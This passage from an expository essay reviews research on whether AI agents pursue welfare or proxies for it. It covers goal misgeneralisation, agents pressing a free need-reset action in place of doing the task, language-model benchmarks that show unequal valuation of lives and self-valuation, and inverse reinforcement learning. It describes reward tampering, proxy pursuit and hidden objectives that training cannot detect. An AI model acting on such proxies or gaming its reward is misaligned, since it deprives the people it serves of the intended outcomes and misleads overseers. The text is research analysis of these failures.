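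More varied training can prevent the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random position in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 percent of the level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare the cases that expose a proxy can be before training fails to correct it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops when the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy can meet this standard if the proxy leads to a bad result in only a fraction $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ of training cases. For example, if 1 percent of an allocator's training districts have thatched holiday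 cottages, the allocator can fund thatch everywhere and lose at most 0.01 on average. Training that allows a shortfall of 0.02 need not correct this.

In one set of experiments, a simulated mouse learned to go to a corner where there was usually cheese. Ordinary training did not teach it to seek the cheese itself until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes. A version of the keys task needed a similar share of cases where the goal and its proxy differed, while a task with cheese on a dish needed about 1 percent. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

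A different training method makes revealing cases more common. It selects levels $\theta$ where the agent's policy $\pi$ has the most *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method trains it on more mazes of that kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In practice, the most advanced version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but the researchers had given it the best possible score for every level. When it had to estimate those scores in the keys task, it did worse than ordinary training.

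To apply the method to welfare, the trainers would need to know how much welfare the best available act would produce in each training case. They may be no more able to work this out than the agent is. They would also have to measure welfare correctly in the unusual cases where the proxy fails.

Other researchers have tried to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, with either one goal or two goals in sequence. They then made the agents choose between pairs drawn from 24 objects, most of which had never been their goals. If each object $A$ has a score $s_A$, a simple model of consistent preferences is

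$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the other pairs. The preferences were thus fairly consistent, even though training had never required the agents to choose between these objects.

Shape influenced those preferences more than colour did. By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Designers therefore can't assume that the same kind of feature will always become the proxy.

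The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage lasted through the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. Similarly, an allocator that has already learned to favour thatch might learn little about earth floors from later examples in which poor households have both. Brown and Young's agents only moved around small mazes, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to larger systems.

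### A need the agent can satisfy without doing the task

Designers can build needs into an agent as one kind of proxy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three artificial needs that grew over time and rewarded them for reducing those needs. An agent could satisfy its needs by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. These were useful steps in its main task, which was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

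If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$, the total drive is $D = \sum_k h_k^2$ and the reward at each step is the reduction in $D$. Every need starts at 0.5, so $D_0 = 0.75$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

An agent therefore can't earn unlimited reward by satisfying its needs over and over. Metoyer tested whether this limit makes the signal safe by adding an action that reset all the needs to zero and did nothing else. The table shows one set of 20 training runs for each condition.

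| Rewards and actions | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a free reset action | 1 of 20 |
| Reset action costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Reset action costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |

Across all settings of this task, agents with a free reset action learned it in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. In a second task, the results were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

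These agents scored poorly even on the reward they were trained on. The best strategies Metoyer found were to press reset once or twice and then complete the task, for a total reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents averaged about 0.7. Their actions stayed nearly random, and when needs grew slowly, they pressed reset less often than an agent choosing uniformly at random would. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task with this learning method, which is a safer description than saying they learned to tamper.

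Such an agent's shortfall is closer to a failure of training to find a good solution. Someone who saw only its results could easily think its internal objective was satisfaction, since its needs are low and the task is not done. The search that Sorg and colleagues ran would have rejected this set of needs for an agent with a free reset action, because the agent learned the task less often with these needs than without them.

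### Training on collective welfare

Worms, coins and doors are not sums over people. Welfare is the training objective in the AI Economist, a system that sets taxes in a simulated economy. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to choose tax rates while simulated workers learned to gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The system shares the tax revenue equally among the workers. The utility of worker $i$ depends on coins $C_i$ and labour $L_i$:

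$$u_i = \frac{C_i^{0.77} - 1}{0.77} - L_i.$$

The planner's "utilitarian" objective is

$$W = \sum_i \omega_i u_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{1/C_i}{\sum_j 1/C_j}.$$

In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner's taxes closely matched the theoretical optimum, which is given by a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula is no longer optimal in the larger simulation. There, the planner's taxes produced over 8 percent more welfare than the formula's taxes when there were four workers, and over 2 percent more when there were ten.

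The weights make this objective very different from Bentham's sum. If one worker has ten times as many coins as another, an extra coin for the poorer worker counts 1.7 times as much as one for the richer worker under the utility function alone, and 17 times as much with the current weights.

The weights also change with incomes, so $W$ can fall when one worker gains and nobody loses. Suppose one worker has 1 coin and another has 10, and ignore labour. $W$ is then 0.58. If the second worker's coins rise to 100, $W$ falls to 0.43, because more of the weight moves to the poorer worker. A planner that maximises $W$ could therefore have reason to prevent such a gain. This could not happen with fixed positive weights. The planner's improvement of 8 percent is measured in $W$, so we can't tell from it whether the planner took advantage of this flaw.

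Zheng and colleagues also trained planners to maximise equality multiplied by productivity:

$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}(C)\right) \times \sum_i C_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of workers and the Gini index measures inequality. The planner improved on Saez's formula by over 12 percent with four workers and 8.6 percent with ten. This objective ignores labour, so labour is an unmentioned feature. For two people, it equals exactly twice what the poorer one has. In the example of the two households, giving the grant to the poorer one therefore scores 4,000 and giving it to the richer one scores 2,000.

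Whether a policy counts as an improvement can depend on the formula used to measure welfare. According to the first paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), its taxes raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent compared with an economy without taxes. Welfare therefore rises by about 31 percent if we define it as equality multiplied by productivity, but falls by 11 percent if we define it as productivity alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the system's advantage depends on the welfare function and on people responding to taxes only in ways the simulation includes.

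In the world with four workers, the planner learned a tax schedule with the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest rates on the brackets just below and above. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex to explain the planner's schedules intuitively. Some workers learned to pay less tax by moving income between years, but the planner still raised welfare.

When the planner sets tax rates, it can see workers' coins, resources and trades, but not their skill or how hard they have worked. It has to rely on these signs of welfare, even though it was scored on the full formula during training. Its results do not show whether its network represents welfare or only links patterns of trade to tax rates that worked. The researchers trained planners separately for different economies, so high scores there do not show what a planner would do if those signs stopped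 tracking welfare. Testing under that kind of change exposed the CoinRun agent's proxy.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) replaced the welfare formula with a vote. People played an online game in which they could keep money or invest it for everyone's benefit, and an AI system learned to divide the proceeds in a way that a majority would prefer. It learned to compensate players who had started with less and penalise those who contributed little, and its method won the vote against one designed by people. But votes do not measure how much each person gains or loses. If two people gain 1 unit each and a third loses 10, the majority may approve even though total welfare falls by 8.

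A further approach is to train each member of a group to care about the others. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a reward called altruism, which mixes an agent's own reward $r_i$ with the group average $\bar r$:

$$r_i' = (1-p)\,r_i + p\,\bar r.$$

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each agent's reward gives weight $1 - p$ to its own payoff and weight $p$ to the group's average payoff, so that at $p = 1$ the reward is the group's average welfare. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth $4 - 2p$. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is therefore better against either opponent when $p$ exceeds one half.

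A reward for total welfare becomes hard to learn from in larger groups, because each agent is also rewarded for what everyone else does. If the rewards of 100 agents vary independently and by similar amounts, their total varies ten times as much as one agent's own reward. An agent then needs about 100 times as many trials to detect the same effect of its own actions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) reports that this problem gets worse as groups grow, and that agents may not have access to everyone's rewards, for example because of privacy.

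The paper instead gave agents an aversion to unequal rewards, taken from behavioural economics. Like the birds' reward for untried actions, this aversion was a substitute that could help agents achieve what their designers wanted. It led to cooperation in some dilemmas, but its success depended on the task, and other agents could sometimes exploit the resulting behaviour.

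## Tests of language models that must weigh people's welfare

Researchers can give a language model an allocation problem in plain words, without first training it on that problem. Unlike the simulated birds and mice, the model probably already has some concept of welfare, so if it still acts on a proxy, it is unlikely to be because it lacks the concept.

### Sharing out jobs

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models allocate work. In each of 63 cases, a model assigned 50 maths or factual questions, one at a time, to twelve recipients, smaller language models of differing ability. If a recipient failed, the allocating model chose another, so a case lasted about 100 rounds.

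Each job counted as a benefit to whoever received it. Fairness was one minus the Gini index of jobs received, so if $k$ of the twelve recipients share all the jobs equally, fairness is $k/12$. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the answers' cost, which rose with their length. The overall score was fairness times efficiency. Shi and colleagues also scored some simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
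|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of those with the best records so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models concentrated the jobs about as much as an equal split among five to eight recipients would. But even the most efficient model was only 57 percent as efficient as a rule that looks up who has done best so far, and random choice scored higher overall than 15 of the 20 models.

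"Utilitarian" here also means output per unit of cost, which is different from the recipients' total welfare. If every job does its recipient the same amount of good, total welfare depends only on the number of jobs handed out. Choosing weak recipients would then increase total welfare, because each failure creates another job. If each extra job does a recipient less good than the last, total welfare is highest when jobs are shared equally, and every model shared them less equally than random choice did.

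The models relied partly on a public rating of each recipient's general ability, which they saw at the start. This rating was a proxy correlated with good work. The models that people rate highest as chatbots tended to follow it more closely than the leaderboard's top models did, and paid less attention to how well recipients actually performed. Limited memory may explain some of this, because the models saw only the last three rounds, while the rule based on past performance used each recipient's whole record. The bird that could not take into account which corridors it had checked had a similar handicap.

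Instructions also changed the allocations. In a test of ten models, promising a reward for equal shares raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 7.3. Threatening a penalty for inequality had almost the same effect.

### Equal shares and a reluctance to harm

Models favoured equality more clearly in medical cases. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on decisions about patients with rare diseases that required choosing between justice and other values. The models chose justice most often, from 57 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Justice could mean giving more to those in greater need, doing the most good overall or distributing resources equally, and the models mostly chose equal distribution. Equal distribution can fall far short of maximising welfare when some patients are much sicker than others or would benefit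 much more from treatment.

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate nine statements from a psychological questionnaire from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). Five statements concern impartial beneficence, such as giving away money one does not need. The other four concern instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die if that saves more people overall. Each model rated every statement ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, for a total of 540 answers.

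Most of the models agreed with the statements endorsing impartial beneficence but not with those endorsing instrumental harm, whereas a strict utilitarian would agree with both. Ten of the 15 models endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than a sample of ordinary people, who averaged 3.65. Nine endorsed instrumental harm less strongly than people did, and four answered those statements too inconsistently to interpret. Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 5.82 on beneficence and 1.65 on harm. Larger models were closer to ordinary people, with GPT-4 scoring 3.64 on beneficence. All of these models are now several generations old.

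The pattern fits a rule of helping everyone impartially while harming nobody, which resembles the rules that Hooker recommends as a decision procedure. It doesn't show whether a model holds the rule against harm for the sake of welfare. Railton's test is whether the model would revise that rule if it learned that the rule was making people worse off.

The number of people at stake does influence models in some dilemmas. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classified models' written reasoning about trolley problems. More capable models tended to argue from consequences when one group was larger, and from duties when the groups were the same size. Counting lives can't settle a choice between equal groups, so these models may use other principles only when counting gives no answer.

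### How forced choices become an exchange rate

The best-known evidence that models value lives unequally comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they repeated each question with the options in both orders.

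They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To get the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$, calculate

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

and find the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. A computer finds the means and standard deviations that best fit all the answers. For outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in country $X$, the researchers then fit a curve,

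$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X .$$

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as one life in the other.

Suppose a model chooses to save one person in country A over one person in country B in 15 of 20 answers, and ten people in B over one person in B in 17 of 20. Let the square root in the formula equal 1, and set the utility of one life in B to zero. Since 75 percent of a standard bell curve lies below 0.674, one life in A has a utility of 0.674. By the same reasoning, ten lives in B have a utility of 1.036, so $a_B = 1.036/\ln 10 = 0.45$. One life in A then has the same utility as $N$ lives in B when $0.45 \ln N = 0.674$, which gives $N \approx 4.5$.

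Small changes in the answers have large effects on this number.

| One life in A over one in B | Ten lives in B over one in B | Lives in B worth one in A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 4.5 |
| 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 |
| 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 56 |

The model in the last row prefers A no more often than the model in the first row, but its exchange rate is twelve times as high because its choices depend less on the number of people saved. A very high exchange rate can therefore come from insensitivity to numbers as well as from strong favouritism.

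By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Under simple aggregate welfare, any two lives saved would count equally if they had the same amount of well-being ahead of them.

The curve may also conflict with total welfare. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. A model that did this exactly, using this curve, would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving one or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average.

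Reading these numbers as the value of a life is also a problem because the model was asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, given an observation. News that ten people in Japan have been saved from cholera also implies that there is cholera in Japan, which would be surprising and bad. A model could value all lives equally and still prefer to hear that ten people had been saved in a country where cholera is common. How far this explains GPT-4o's rates depends on what each outcome implied about the rest of the world.

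### How far the answers shift

The choices of the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested were mostly consistent, with fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples forming a preference cycle of the kind that Tversky found in people. The rankings also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, inserted them into long software logs or altered their punctuation.

The order of the options mattered more. When a choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and their utility model fitted the data much better after averaging, which supports their interpretation. But a study that uses only one order can get a badly misleading result. *How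 Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how their agreement with those opinions changed. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the direction of the change.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The study collected over 1.2 million choices, and the part on utilities covered 50 outcomes.

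The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied considerably. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Rankings of human lives in different regions were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death in each of six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

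Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" set at zero. When the second utility is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio greatly, which may explain why the rate for one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of about 38 or more. This is less likely to explain the shifts in the rate between lives and large sums of money, which still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

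In a related test of how Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries, changing the context had a statistically significant effect in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30. Mazeika and colleagues' checks on wording therefore give little assurance that a model would answer the same way when doing a different job. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the context changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expected.

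*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models one system's repeated choices as a mixture of several rankings, and finds that this predicts them better than a single ranking does. An allocator whose choices come from such a mixture has no single exchange rate to measure, although averaging its answers will always produce a single figure.

Letting models decline to choose can make a much larger difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these two answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. A study that allows only "A" or "B" would record a preference in all of these cases.

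Models do not always use an option to avoid choosing. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and models decided which patient should receive a kidney and could flip a coin instead. People often flipped the coin when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models rarely did. A model may therefore be noncommittal about abstract values and still pick a patient rather than flip a coin.

### Why a stable rate need not be an objective

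Even if a model gave the same exchange rate in every context, the rate would describe its answers to questions about outcomes. The model might still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Looking up scores in a fixed table would also produce consistent choices, without any attempt to bring about an outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this directly on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used the same forced-choice method to compare lives saved across religions, nationalities and species, and to compare political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in newer models.

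Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models, which were not told which outcome was at stake, judged 8,400 pairs of entries. Excluding ties, they chose the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

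The models were evidently not doing their best, even for a good cause. When the prompt promised money for a children's hospital, adding an instruction to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. We therefore can't explain the earlier result by saying that nearly all the outcomes were good, so a model that cared about them would do its best in both versions. The models did respond to bad causes. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause.

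Preferences may have more influence on other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which preferences predicted a model's donation advice and which requests it refused. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60 percent of the time. But these answers are judgments about which outcome is better, and a model can give them without working towards that outcome.

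A model's stated principles also do not reliably predict its choices. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by how often each model favoured them in abstract comparisons, and again by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to choose in both. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline the abstract comparisons, which removed its weakest preferences. For many models, the correlation fell to zero or below when they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, because they then made so few definite choices. Putting a model's own ranking in its instructions did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and made the match worse for the Claude models.

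### Whether longer thinking moves choices towards total welfare

If a model aims at total welfare and falls short only because it calculates too little, more thinking should bring its choices closer to the ones that maximise welfare. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios, first with their reasoning mode off (or at its minimum) and then with it on. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode.

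Reasoning changed the verdict in 1 to 9 percent of scenarios and the moral theory that the model named as its basis in 9 to 19 percent. The share of answers that DeepSeek-V3.1 called utilitarian rose from 43 to 48 percent, and GPT-5.5's rose from 30 to 34 percent, but neither shift was statistically significant. The average amount of extra thinking ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the test provides little evidence of how prolonged thought would affect Claude's answers.

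In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test on four OpenAI models with varied wording. In the standard trolley case, GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian because it often refused to answer "Should I...?" When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models gave mostly utilitarian answers. In the footbridge case, where saving five people requires pushing one to his death, reasoning models still tended to give more utilitarian answers, though they often refused or gave the opposite answer.

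*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests 14 models on 27 dilemmas. It finds that reasoning makes models more decisive, but that the prompt often matters more than the type of model.

These dilemmas are a poor test of whether computation is the limit, because it takes hardly any to work out that five deaths are worse than one. A model that refuses to push the man is probably following a rule against doing so, and extra time gives it no new information about the number of deaths. We would expect reasoning to have this small effect if the models' principles lead them away from maximizing total welfare in these cases.

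Shi and colleagues had models allocate jobs over 100 rounds and limited how much they could write before each decision. When DeepSeek-V3 could write only one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose, and other models showed the same pattern. Longer reasoning moved choices away from output and towards equal shares. Whether this increased total welfare depends on how quickly the benefit of extra jobs diminishes, which the benchmark doesn't specify. The result counts against the idea that these models were trying to maximise output but lacked the time to work out how. A rule that needs only a running record of each recipient's results was more efficient than all of the models.

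A better test would use a problem whose welfare-maximising answer the researchers know but the model must work to find, such as choosing among 30 interacting programmes. The researchers could then measure how much welfare the model's choice produces as its thinking time increases. If welfare rose steadily towards the maximum, limited computation would plausibly explain the model's worse choices when it had less time. If welfare levelled off well below the maximum, the model would more likely be pursuing a different objective or be unable to use the extra time.

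Discussion between models is another way to add reasoning. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), copies of the same model discussed dilemmas for six rounds. For each of six models, the group was more willing than a single copy to approve of breaking a moral norm for the greater good. The reasons seemed to differ between models. Some became more impartial, which is a step towards counting everyone's welfare equally. Others changed their preferences about taking action, and a group that just favours acting will also approve of harmful acts that do too little good to justify them.

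## Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour

Several objectives may explain the same record of an agent's choices. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning extends this to sequences of actions. Researchers watch an agent act and look for a reward that would explain its behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they supply the reward and a system learns how to act.

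Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find rewards for training machines to do the same tasks. A reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of what the agent does in every situation. It can also apply to situations the observer hasn't seen, which is why engineers have used inferred rewards to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads.

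Even if an agent always acts perfectly, its behaviour can fit more than one set of rewards. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless because the ranking of outcomes also stays the same. Sometimes quite different rewards make the same behaviour best in one environment, but an observer can usually tell them apart by watching the agent in enough other environments.

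Bounded agents make mistakes, so observers need a model of error. The most common one makes better acts more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the reward from act $a$, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. In the example of the two households, where the grant does about 0.6 units more good in the poorer one, an allocator with $\beta = 3.7$ chooses the poorer household 90 percent of the time. If the richer household's income were 1,400 instead of 10,000, the same allocator would choose the poorer one just 64 percent of the time, because a mistake would lose less welfare.

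### What eight choices out of ten show

Suppose an allocator faces ten pairs of households like the original one and gives the grant to the poorer household in eight of them. It might be maximising welfare and making mistakes at some rate $\varepsilon$, or it might be indifferent between households and choosing at random. The evidence favours the welfare-maximiser by the ratio of the probabilities that each would make these choices:

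$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^8\,\varepsilon^2}{0.5^{10}}.$$

| Assumed error rate | Odds in favour of the welfare-maximiser |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 to 1 |
| 10% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 20% | 6.9 to 1 |
| 40% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |

An observer who started out undecided and assumed an error rate of 10 percent would now be 82 percent confident that the allocator maximises welfare. One who assumed an error rate of 1 percent would conclude that it is probably indifferent, because a welfare-maximiser with that error rate would hardly ever make two mistakes in ten choices. With an assumed error rate of 50 percent, the choices provide no evidence, because a welfare-maximiser that is wrong half the time behaves the same way as an indifferent allocator.

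More data reduces only some of this uncertainty. If the allocator chose the poorer household 80 times in 100, the odds would rise to about 2.8 million to 1 at an error rate of 10 percent but would still be even at an error rate of 50 percent.

The table stops at an error rate of 50 percent, but the formula also applies to higher rates. An allocator that tries to *minimise* welfare but errs 80 percent of the time chooses the poorer household 80 percent of the time, just like a welfare-maximiser that errs 20 percent of the time. Any record of choices therefore fits both equally well. Most of us would dismiss the minimiser because we reasonably expect agents not to fail that consistently, but that expectation doesn't come from the allocator's choices.

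### Opposite objectives, identical behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this into a general argument. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and limits. They assume that the observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$, but knows it perfectly, down to what the agent would do in every situation.

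Even then, the behaviour is compatible with any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from it. Suppose an allocator always gives the grant to the poorer household. Four explanations fit this behaviour.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | Picks the act with the highest reward |
| Total welfare with a minus sign | Picks the act with the lowest reward |
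| 1 for giving to the poorer household, 0 for anything else | Picks the act with the highest reward |
| 0 for everything | Gives to the poorer household whatever the reward is |

The allocator in the second row has the opposite objective to the one in the first, but it also plans backwards, so the two reversals cancel out. The same trick works for any agent. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

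$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, since the two explanations agree in all of them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanations in the last two rows are even simpler, because they contain hardly anything beyond the information needed to reproduce the agent's behaviour, which any explanation must include.

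A sensible account of a person probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. To separate this bias from what people really wanted, an observer would have to know exactly how large the bias was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible account is longer as a conjecture. They also point out that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. But the reversal is simple enough to be short in any ordinary language.

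Even if the sensible and backwards explanations predict the same behaviour, it matters which is true when somebody else acts on the answer. An assistant helping the allocator in the second row would try to lower welfare. It also matters when designers improve the planner. If they copied that allocator's objective into a system that picks the act with the highest reward, the new system would give the grant to the richer household.

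Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. We don't assume, for example, that someone who misses a train wanted to miss it.

Some of these assumptions are easier to justify for a machine than for a person. The engineers who wrote a chess program's search procedure know that it picks the highest-scoring move and how many positions it examines. They know much less about a trained network. Training favours systems that score well, so a system that consistently chose the worst actions for its objective would survive training only if that objective were also reversed. It would then behave like a sensible system in training, and we could not detect the reversal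 from its score. We have to assume that training is unlikely to produce two errors that cancel out.

### Modelling the limits of search

The usual model of error also assumes that mistakes depend only on how much reward is at stake, and ignores how hard the best act is to find. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a maze that contains an orange star and a blue one. When both are easy to find, the agent goes to the orange star. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out, it goes to the blue one. The usual model can't explain the change, because the orange star's value and the length of the route to it are the same in both cases. An agent that prefers orange but can look only a few steps ahead would behave this way.

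Jacob and colleagues therefore infer an agent's rewards together with how much it searches. They tested this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves in new situations, compared with 20 percent for the usual model. The test was easy in one respect, because the agents used the same search procedure that the model assumed. But the approach also matched or beat the usual model on human chess moves and on people's descriptions of colours, and it inferred deeper search for more skilled chess players.

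Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, can infer a goal even when the agent fails to reach it. In their example, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key to get closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. No agent that planned perfectly for the blue gem would do this. The method works as follows:

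1. Guess many combinations of a goal and a partial plan, where each plan comes from a search that stops after a limited number of steps.
2. Watch the agent's next action, and give more weight to the combinations that predicted it.
3. Drop the combinations that fit badly, and replace them with variations on better ones.
4. Extend a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or something unexpected happens.

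This method often takes far less computation than the standard methods Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with, because the observer doesn't have to find the best plan for every possible goal. Their version chose from a fixed set of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends it to goals the observer didn't list in advance, and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies similar ideas to robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations.

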